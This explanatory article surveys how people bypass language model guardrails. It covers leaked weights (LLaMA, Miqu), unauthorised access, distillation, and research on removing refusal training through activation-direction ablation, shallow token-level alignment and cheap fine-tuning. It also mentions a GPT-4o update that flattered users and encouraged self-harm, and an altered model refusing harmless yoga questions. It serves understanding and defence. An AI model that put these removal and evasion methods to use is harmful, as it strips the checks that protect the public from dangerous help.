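# How leaked model weights and reverse-engineered safety filters let people bypass language model guardrails

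## What are a language model's guardrails, and who can reach them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a fragment at a time, by calculating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that can explain how a vaccine works can often explain a good deal about the disease too, so the companies that offer these systems add guardrails, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Some guardrails are part of the model, while others are separate programs on the company's computers or checks on how customers behave over time.

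People mainly bypass guardrails by obtaining the model and running it elsewhere, or by working out how the surrounding filters distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and wording their requests to pass. How well either approach works depends on where each guardrail runs and which parts of the system they can access.

### Weights, base models and refusal training

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units in layers, each layer passing signals to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection in that network, and a current model has billions of them. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. During training, an algorithm checks the model's output against examples and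 adjusts the weights a little after each error. The trained weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model and adjust the weights further.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the base model, which contains most of the knowledge the finished product will have. Given the opening of a document, the base model continues it, but it has no settled role as an assistant and no particular tendency to decline anything. In post-training, which takes much less computation, the developer trains the base model to answer questions and follow instructions.

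Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and adds no separate refusal module. A base model and the refusing model trained from it can have the same number of weights and differ only in the values of those weights.

The weights are also only part of the product that customers use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Someone who copies a model's weights doesn't get the rest of the system.

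### The guardrails, from the training data outwards

The earliest guardrail is applied before training, when a developer can remove dangerous material from the data. A model that has never processed certain virology papers should be less able to help someone misuse them. The effect is in the weights themselves, which don't encode what was removed. Sorting the data is hard because it runs to trillions of words in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computation of the training run that followed, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge of whole scientific fields than for preventing behaviors such as toxicity. Some knowledge also can't be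 sorted into harmful and harmless, because defenders need it as much as attackers do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coding ability, which is valuable to customers and useful for breaking into computers.

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information that it does know. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes answers like the well-rated ones more probable. Developers add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse the requests that got through. They can only train against failures they have found or can construct, so outsiders keep finding new ones. The result is a learned tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics, and it errs in both directions. NPR describes harmful requests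 that go through and users who complain that the model refused innocent ones. The tendency can also arise unplanned. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer xAI as saying that its models tend to refuse malicious requests without any safety-specific training data.

The system prompt is the simplest guardrail, since it is only text. The chatbot's operator writes instructions, and the software places them ahead of the user's words each time the model runs. xAI uses its system prompt to enforce what it calls a basic refusal policy. An operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, but the prompt works only because the model was trained to follow such text. A company keeps its own chatbot's prompt on its servers, while someone running a model on a private computer can write any prompt or none. In an exercise that took a week,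 the security firm Mindgard interfered with the system instructions of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to produce dangerous information, CBS News reported.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. An input filter can block a request before the main model processes it, and an output filter can stop an answer partway through. Good filters check the whole conversation, because a user can spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends this, and also treats filters as one layer among several, since indirect phrasing often gets past them. A related safeguard monitors the model's internal signals, instead of the text, while the model computes an answer. Filters add computation to every request, so providers have a reason to keep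 them small.

Filters run in different places. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that act while a model is in use, Anthropic's safety classifiers run on the server side, where the customer cannot remove them. OpenAI also supplies a guardrail framework, but the application's developer writes the rules and runs the checks. Two applications built on the same hosted model can therefore have quite different filters.

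Account-level monitoring can detect misuse that no single message reveals. The provider keeps records and looks for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that the company attributes to three Chinese laboratories collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. One typical prompt asked only for expert data analysis, but variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A filter that judged each request alone would not have caught this. Such monitoring works only when every request passes through the provider's servers.

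Developers of hosted models usually combine these measures so that one may stop a request that another misses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on its own scale. Before the release, OpenAI listed more reliable refusal of harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, monitoring that can halt apparently unauthorised activity, and access to the most advanced cyber functions for a smaller group of users. Of these, only the refusals are built into the weights, while the other measures depend on OpenAI running the model.

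### Levels of access

Outsiders can stand at very different distances from all this. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the person can do | Where filters and records are |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting in an app | Type requests and read answers | On the provider's servers |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software, in bulk, and usually write the system prompt | On the provider's servers, plus anything the customer's application adds |
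| Fine-tuning as a service | Submit examples from which the provider trains a customised copy | On the provider's servers, where the copy stays |
| Software on one's own device | Inspect and test whatever the product installs, such as a filter, instructions or a small model | Partly or wholly on the device |
| Full weights | Run, study, alter and pass on the model | Only where the holder chooses to put them |

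Security researchers describe the same range in fewer terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and analysing outputs, grey-box access as that plus a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including to the weights and the ability to fine-tune them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three such levels and matches them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

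Fine-tuning as a service lets customers change a model's weights without obtaining them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA lists it among the ways users can get around some safeguards of closed models. But the provider still runs the customised copy and can examine the training examples, filter the answers or shut the copy down.

Software on a device is harder to place on Bengio and colleagues' scale of release options, which goes straight from fine-tuning through an interface to downloadable weights. When a product installs its filter on a phone, the owner can test that filter as often as they like without the provider counting the attempts, as it could if the filter ran on a server. How much this exposes depends on what the product installs and how well the manufacturer has locked it.

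The bottom row also needs a qualification, because many people use open-weight models, whose developers have deliberately published the weights, through someone else's servers. That host can add filters and keep records like any other provider. The guardrails disappear when a person runs the model on hardware they control, which anyone with the hardware can do once the weights are published.

### Leak, theft, release, unauthorised use and copying

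News reports use the word "leak" for several different events, and the difference decides which guardrails the other party still has to face.

A leak is the release of weights, code or internal rules without the owner's consent. A theft means taking them without consent, and the thief may well keep the copy private. A theft becomes a leak if the thief publishes the files, but a leak can also start with someone who had them legitimately. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times story, says weights are worth stealing because the thief gains much of the model's ability without paying to develop it, and can use it without the restrictions the company imposes on the public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

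In an open-weight release, a developer deliberately makes public the same kind of file that a leak exposes. The distribution method doesn't show whether a model was released or leaked. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer file-sharing protocol that a leaker could also use. A developer who plans to publish can test modified versions of the model and remove harmful material from the training data beforehand, while one who expected to keep the weights on its own servers may have relied on filters that aren't part of the stolen files. Closed models are also more capable on average.

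People can use a hosted model without authorisation and without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 a group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for a contractor of the company. Fortune (2026) described the model as leaked, but according to the Bloomberg report it relays, the group had only gained use of it. The model was still running in an environment that Anthropic or its vendor could close. A cruder method is to buy access through a stolen account. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Financial Times report, Google's threat researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a replacement if the provider blocks the first account, which suggests that account-level monitoring hinders them.

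Copying a model by training another on its answers is called distillation, and it produced the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. The copier sends many requests, saves the answers and trains a different model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A company that does it to a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms, gets new weights with some of the original's abilities without obtaining the original weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on such campaigns. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the advisory named six Chinese companies and dated the activity back to at least late 2024. Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but the argument is fairly clear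 for filters and monitoring, because copying a model's answers doesn't copy those. Whether the new model keeps the original's refusals is less certain, because that depends on which answers the copier collects and what training follows.

### One request on two computers

Suppose somebody asks a hosted chatbot for practical help in making a weapon that could kill many people. They first need an account, so the provider has at least an address and perhaps a payment card. An input filter on the provider's server scores the request together with the earlier conversation and may block it. If the request passes, the server adds the system prompt and runs the model, which is likely to refuse because of its refusal training. If the model answers anyway, the quality of the answer depends on what it learned in pre-training, so removing dangerous data from the training set can make the answer less useful.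 An output filter checks the text as it is generated and can cut it off partway. The provider keeps a record of the exchange, so monitoring can connect it to a question about ingredients that the same account asked last week. Staff can then ban the user and adjust the filters for every other customer.

Now the same person sends the same request to an open-weight model on a computer at home. They need no account and, after the download, no internet connection. There is no input filter, and the person can write the system prompt or leave it blank. If nobody has altered this copy, it still has its refusal training and may well decline, and it still lacks whatever the developer removed from the training data. If it does answer, no output filter checks the text and no provider records it. The person can rephrase the request as many times as they like without anyone noticing. Some developers publish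 a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable for honest users, but a user who does not want it can easily switch it off.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". That is true of the filters, the provider's system prompt and the monitoring as soon as someone runs the model at home. The effects of refusal training and the gaps in the model's knowledge remain in the downloaded weights, which the user can change.

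The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because every copy already downloaded keeps working. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

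## Which models have leaked, and what did the leaks expose?

The weights of a Meta language model leaked in March 2023, a week after the company started sharing them with selected researchers. A model from the French company Mistral leaked ten months later. These are the clearest cases of leaked weights, because both companies reacted in ways that confirmed the files were theirs. Both leaks apparently came from people who had received the files with permission, rather than from a break-in. Intruders have since accessed several AI companies' systems, but they mostly stole passwords or customer data, or used a model for free.

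### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models, the largest with 65 billion weights, and did not offer a chatbot. Researchers applied for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case, CyberScoop reported. Meta also accepted government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were keeping their newest models on their own servers, so Meta was giving outsiders much more access than its competitors did. To prevent misuse, it relied on choosing who received the weights.

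On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to download LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass the file on to each other, so no single server holds it. Someone then formally proposed adding the link to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the proposal as a joke about the application process. 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their own machines. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

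Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it defended its way of releasing the model. Within days it was sending takedown notices. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, removed copies at Meta's request, and GitHub later removed a project that helped people download the weights. By claiming rights over the files, Meta also confirmed that they were real. The takedowns did not affect copies that people already had.

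The leaked LLaMA files were base models, so they had no refusal training to bypass. Meta wasn't running LLaMA as a service either, so there were no filters or account records to evade. The leak bypassed little beyond Meta's screening of applicants. Approved researchers had the same files as anonymous downloaders and could have used them to generate the same harmful text. After the leak, Meta no longer knew who had the model, and people could get it without accepting the licence terms that approved users had accepted.

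In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising LLaMA's release and asking how the company had assessed the risks beforehand. They said that when asked to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and begging for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. It was fair to criticise Meta for distributing a model without refusal training, since the company could have foreseen that copies would spread. But the senators were comparing a base model with a finished product, and LLaMA would have written the note for an approved user too.

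A base model is awkward to use as an assistant until it is trained to follow instructions, but that training turned out to be cheap. Ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had trained this way for less than $600. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reported that the Stanford team was withholding its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The article noted the irony that people with bad intentions would use the leaked model anyway while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. It still favoured wide access, arguing that earlier open models such as BLOOM had so far done much more good than harm.

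In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including a chat version it had trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Miqu, January 2024

The next leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral then offered only as a hosted model. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The company had built the model on Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

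Mensch added that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that it takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help the owner recognise a copy. Neither stopped people from using the model. Some users converted the rounded weights back into a format suited to further training, although this couldn't restore the lost precision.

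Unlike LLaMA, Miqu had already been trained to follow instructions, so anyone who downloaded it could use it as an assistant straight away, without an account or whatever checks Mistral ran on its own servers. Mistral responded mildly, with Mensch suggesting on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting the company. Mistral had less to lose than Meta because Miqu was already old and Mistral regularly published other models.

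Meta screened individual applicants, while Mistral trusted a customer whose employees it hadn't chosen. Every organisation that receives the files adds people who can copy them, and any one of those people can leak them.

### Break-ins and unauthorised use in 2026

Anthropic faced a similar problem in April 2026, when a group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the access was reported. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic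 said it was investigating.

As with LLaMA, people without approval used a restricted model. But the approved companies connected to Mythos remotely and had no model files to pass on, so the unapproved users would lose access once Anthropic closed the connection. They got around Anthropic's limits on who could use the model, but the model's refusals and any filters on the server could still work.

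Intruders may have taken some model weights from Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). A month later, Fireworks announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). Secrets are digital keys that give people and programs access to other systems. 林 describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

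Of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, this one comes closest to a theft of weights, but the wording is ambiguous. An "incomplete" model might be one still in training, which a thief could run. It might also be a few of the many files that make up a finished model, which would be nearly useless without the rest. The customers' models may well have been adapted from open-weight ones, since running open-weight models is part of Fireworks' business. In that case a thief would gain the customer's private work, but anyone could already download the original model and remove its guardrails.

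The attackers also seem to have had other aims. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known, profit-seeking criminal group. In a second breach, on 24 October, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own work there. Fireworks connected the breaches to a wider wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators had seen this cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day, and some organisations as much as $1 million in total. Criminals who resell access have more use for a working account than for a stolen model file, because running the model themselves would require expensive hardware.

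Hugging Face suffered its own break-in in July 2026. The attackers used automated agents, and the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers reached internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Tampering would have posed a different danger from a leak, because people could have unknowingly downloaded altered models.

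### Testing a claimed leak

Some claimed leaks may never have happened. By 1 November 2026 an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, had uploaded what they said was part of Anthropic's next large model, and others challenged it as a fake. The uploader described the full model in *numbat* as having about 14 trillion weights and said Anthropic had saved it partway through pre-training. They listed only the first of 772 files and promised the rest later. In a list of questions and answers on the page, burner22 said the model was real.

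The uploader's first piece of evidence was the name "Numbat", which had appeared as the codename of an unreleased model in the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had published that code by mistake in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code but no weights. Anyone could have copied the name once the code was public, so it would have been better evidence if the uploader had used it before March.

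The uploader also pointed out that the files agreed with each other. Fourteen trillion weights stored at about four and a half bits each, which is normal for the format the uploader named, would take up nearly 7.9 terabytes. The uploader gave a total of 7.72, which is close enough given that the number of weights is rounded. The accompanying software also had a place for every block of numbers in the files, but a forger who wrote both the software and the list of files would make them match. Random numbers converted into that format would also pass the uploader's more technical checks, which concern how the numbers were rounded.

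The upload's size is no better as evidence. Hugging Face listed the upload at 6.8 trillion weights, probably because each byte in the files holds two weights. The site takes this figure from a description at the start of each file and never reads the weights themselves, according to *vacuum-16t*, the page for a model that someone uploaded to protest against companies boasting about size. The site lists that model at 16.5 trillion weights, although the model contains nothing.

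Running a suspected leak and comparing it with the original is a much better test. People came to suspect Mistral when Miqu appeared by putting the same questions to Miqu and to Mistral's hosted model. Similar answers suggest a leak, and shared mistakes are stronger evidence, though a model trained on another's answers can also come to resemble it. Nobody can run this test with one file out of 772. Even a complete copy of Numbat would have been hard to judge by its style, because burner22 described it as a base model without post-training, which wouldn't be expected to sound like Claude.

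An examiner with a single file can still check whether its numbers came from a trained model. Training leaves patterns that random filler lacks. For instance, models tend to represent words with related meanings by similar rows of numbers. If the file contains those rows, the examiner can look for this pattern without running the model. Finding it would show that somebody had trained the model, but not who. A forger could have cut up the weights of a published model, so the examiner would also have to compare the file with those.

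Only the developer can determine quickly and with near certainty whether the file is genuine, by comparing it with its own saved copies. But the developer has a reason to stay quiet, because if it denies every hoax, the first time it declines to comment will seem to confirm a leak.

Examiners also have to protect themselves, because uploads often include software for loading the model. In spring 2026 someone copied the page of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, and added a malicious program. The security company HiddenLayer found that the program displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader, then installed software that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026).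 The attacker may have inflated that number, so Numbat's 5,846 downloads don't indicate whether it is real. Numbat also came with its own software, which isn't necessarily malicious, but an examiner can read the weights without running it.

Someone who had never had access to Anthropic's computers could have produced all of burner22's evidence, so Numbat seems more likely to be a hoax than a leak and doesn't belong on the list with LLaMA and Miqu. If it were real, it would be a base model with no refusals to remove, but few people could run it. The uploader estimated that just holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's specialised AI chips, while the smallest LLaMA ran on a home computer.

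### Why nobody can recall a leak

Once the weights are on other people's computers, the developer can't switch them off or count the copies. A takedown notice works only on a website that the developer can identify and that will comply. BitTorrent has no central site hosting the files, so people who already had them could keep sharing them after Meta had links removed in 2023.

As the files spread, users also round the weights to save space, convert them for other software or train them further. A website that blocks only exact copies of the original will let these altered versions through. The owner can still ask the website to remove them, but somebody has to recognise them first.

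Legal threats deter some people, mostly those with something to lose. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights, and a company would take a risk by building a product on stolen weights. Leaked models also become outdated. Within five months of the LLaMA leak, people could legally download Llama 2, which was better, so most had little reason to seek out the leaked files. This is less reassuring when a leaked model can help with something dangerous, because it keeps that ability after better models appear.

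Deliberate releases are just as hard to take back, even after a day. In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of models trained to follow instructions, and withdrew them almost immediately. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check on how readily a model produces abusive or harmful text. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and they put copies back on Hugging Face. Microsoft's licence for the largest model allowed anyone to share copies of it.

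## Why does refusal training fail once someone holds the weights?

The leaked LLaMA files had no refusals to remove, but most chat models that companies have published since then refuse harmful requests by default. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with little effort and leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. This is possible mainly because refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them.

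### A signal that refusal depends on

When a model processes text, each layer calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations change with every request, while the weights stay the same. Researchers can search the activations for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour, then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes.

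In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one pattern, which they call a direction, that refusal depended on. Suppressing it greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Strengthening the direction was an important check because suppressing it might have reduced refusals simply by damaging the model generally.

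The researchers then made the change permanent by altering the weights. Users of a hosted model can influence its activations only through their prompts, but someone with the weights can measure the activations directly and change the calculations that produce them. After that change, they no longer need clever prompts to get around refusals.

The system prompt affected some altered models much more than others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the largest Llama 2 complied with 4% when it ran with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 63% without it. Someone running the model at home could choose to leave the prompt out. The prompt made little difference to Alibaba's Qwen models.

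Later research found that refusal involves more than a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that many directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that safety refusals produce different patterns inside a model from refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond its abilities. But strengthening any of these patterns had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core that all the refusals share, with other parts that shape the wording of each kind. Suppressing one pattern left other parts of the refusal mechanism in place, so a crude alteration may not remove every refusal.

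*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces refusal to weights in the network's middle blocks and in its MLP layers, which process each fragment of text separately.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways to train refusal, using three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Training on written reasoning that justified each safety decision produced a distinct kind of refusal inside all three models. But no method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving the model's general ability and keeping refusals easy to correct with small edits. Some of these aims may conflict, because if a developer can correct a model's refusals with a small edit, an outsider may be able to break them just as easily. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes building several independent pathways into a model, each able to trigger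 a refusal, so that the model can still refuse if one is suppressed.

### The first words of an answer

Refusal training also has most of its effect at the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to a small Llama 2 chat model, and 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then measured how much chat models and their base models differed in predicting each token of a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

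A language model chooses each fragment partly based on what it has already written, so the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. The Llama 2 base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with the opening words of a refusal, the figure fell to as low as 2%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining a request don't usually fulfil it. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe in tests by changing little more than the opening words of its answers.

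The chance that a chat model would complete a harmful answer rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of that answer.

Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to how developers train refusals. People who write example answers for a model rarely write one that begins to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to correct. Both methods therefore rarely train the model on the later parts of a harmful answer.

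This also helps explain why a little further training does so much damage. The researchers trained the Llama 2 chat model on a small set of harmful examples, and after only six adjustments to the weights, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most for the first few fragments of an answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of a standard training method still faded as an answer went on. Well into the answer, a model trained in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as one trained with the standard method. That helps against someone who supplies the opening words of the answer, but someone with the weights can still retrain the model.

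A model can also detect harm without refusing. *Minionese* describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks, or requests phrased to get past the guardrails, suppressed the refusal while the model still registered the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer continued, if researchers measured them at the right point. A company running the model could use these signs to stop the answer, but a person running it at home can ignore them.

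### Undoing training with more training

The earliest methods for removing refusals used further training. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 training a model with 70 billion weights and cut its refusal rate to about 1%. Other researchers found the same year that such training did little harm to a model's general abilities. Arditi and colleagues' method was simpler because it required no examples of harmful answers.

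In February, Microsoft (2026) reported weakening the refusals of 15 open-weight models from six developers by training each on just one example, using a technique that developers normally use to make models safer. The example didn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became more willing to help with every category of harm in a standard test. If different kinds of refusal share a core, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found, it makes sense that weakening one would affect the others. None of the 15 models had more than about 20 billion weights, so the largest models might be harder to change.

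Microsoft notes that refusal training still reduces harmful answers in many real products. It advises companies that adapt models for their own purposes to repeat their safety tests along with their usual tests of ability. Qi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on harmless examples accidentally weakened refusals, so these companies have reason to be careful even with innocent data.

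Fine-tuning offered on hosted models can weaken refusals in the same way, although the provider can screen the training examples first.

### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models for their developers, tested how easy it had become to remove a model's guardrails. The FT removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes with a freely available program and no specialist hardware, according to its report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

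An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 was also tested. It responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card information and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. These examples show that the models no longer refused such requests, but not that their technical answers were correct.

Google didn't dispute the result. It called this kind of removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce the danger enough. Assessing a model's abilities first makes sense if Meta expects some users to remove the refusals afterwards.

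The removal program's developer told the FT that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading AI company, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop for about $400 could now do it.

Models stripped of their restrictions vary in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the restrictions from GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, and found in September that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The maker of another stripped GLM-5.3 says that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that Sokhansanj found in 2025 that a broader collection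 of "uncensored" models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. People make these models with different methods and levels of care, so users can't predict from the label alone how a model will respond.

### What removal costs

The FT reports that AI companies have spent millions of dollars on guardrails. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights using less than $5 of computing.

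The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies' spending covers work on many models, while the $5 excludes the researchers' time and the cost of creating the model. But the gap is so large that a fairer comparison would probably still favour the person removing the guardrails. A developer has to find out how a model fails across many subjects and phrasings, then correct those failures without making it refuse harmless requests. Someone removing refusals can suppress the model's general tendency to refuse, without having to decide which requests deserve an answer.

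Removing refusal doesn't seem to reduce ability much either. Arditi and colleagues published before-and-after scores for the largest model in each of the five families they studied. On tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points, and some rose slightly. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had results outside the expected margin of error on these and similar tests.

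TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was an exception, with all five models scoring 1 to 3.5 points lower after the alteration. The researchers point out that its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse. Removing refusals may therefore make a model more willing to go along with a false claim. The researchers consider each of their measures flawed, and small changes on standard tests can't rule out losses on long or unusual tasks.

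Microsoft also found that small amounts of training data could change a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful.

### How many stripped models are there?

Anyone who removes a model's safeguards can upload the result, so most users don't need to do it themselves. Counts of these models on Hugging Face differ widely because researchers and journalists count different things. NPR and Stokel-Walker report the number of models with certain labels. 10a Labs searched for relevant words in several languages, examined the pages of known makers and had an AI model sort the results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) used machine learning to infer whether each model lacked safeguards, based on the models and training data it was built from.

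| Count | Date or period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | About 600 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 of 17,104 examined | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
| Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs | Published September 2025 | 8,608 | Models identified as uncensored |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 | Original stripped models, without repackaged copies |
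| 10a Labs | Same period | 12,360 | Originals, repackaged copies, blends of models and harmful datasets |
| NPR | May 2026 | More than 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models with any of several tags for removed guardrails |

The 3,471 originals are the best guide to how many separate models people have altered. The larger 10a Labs total is mostly compressed copies, 8,164 in all, and three accounts produced 52% of them. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the entries and didn't have people check the results, so some may be wrong. It also didn't cover other model-hosting sites. Counts based on labels depend on what uploaders write, so they can miss a stripped model with an ordinary name.

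Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 of the models they had identified, and all were uncensored. Their definition of "uncensored" includes models that never had safeguards as well as models whose safeguards were removed. The most downloaded model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral published without safeguards. Twenty-five models on the list had more than a million downloads each, but those downloads don't all reflect demand for models with their refusals removed.

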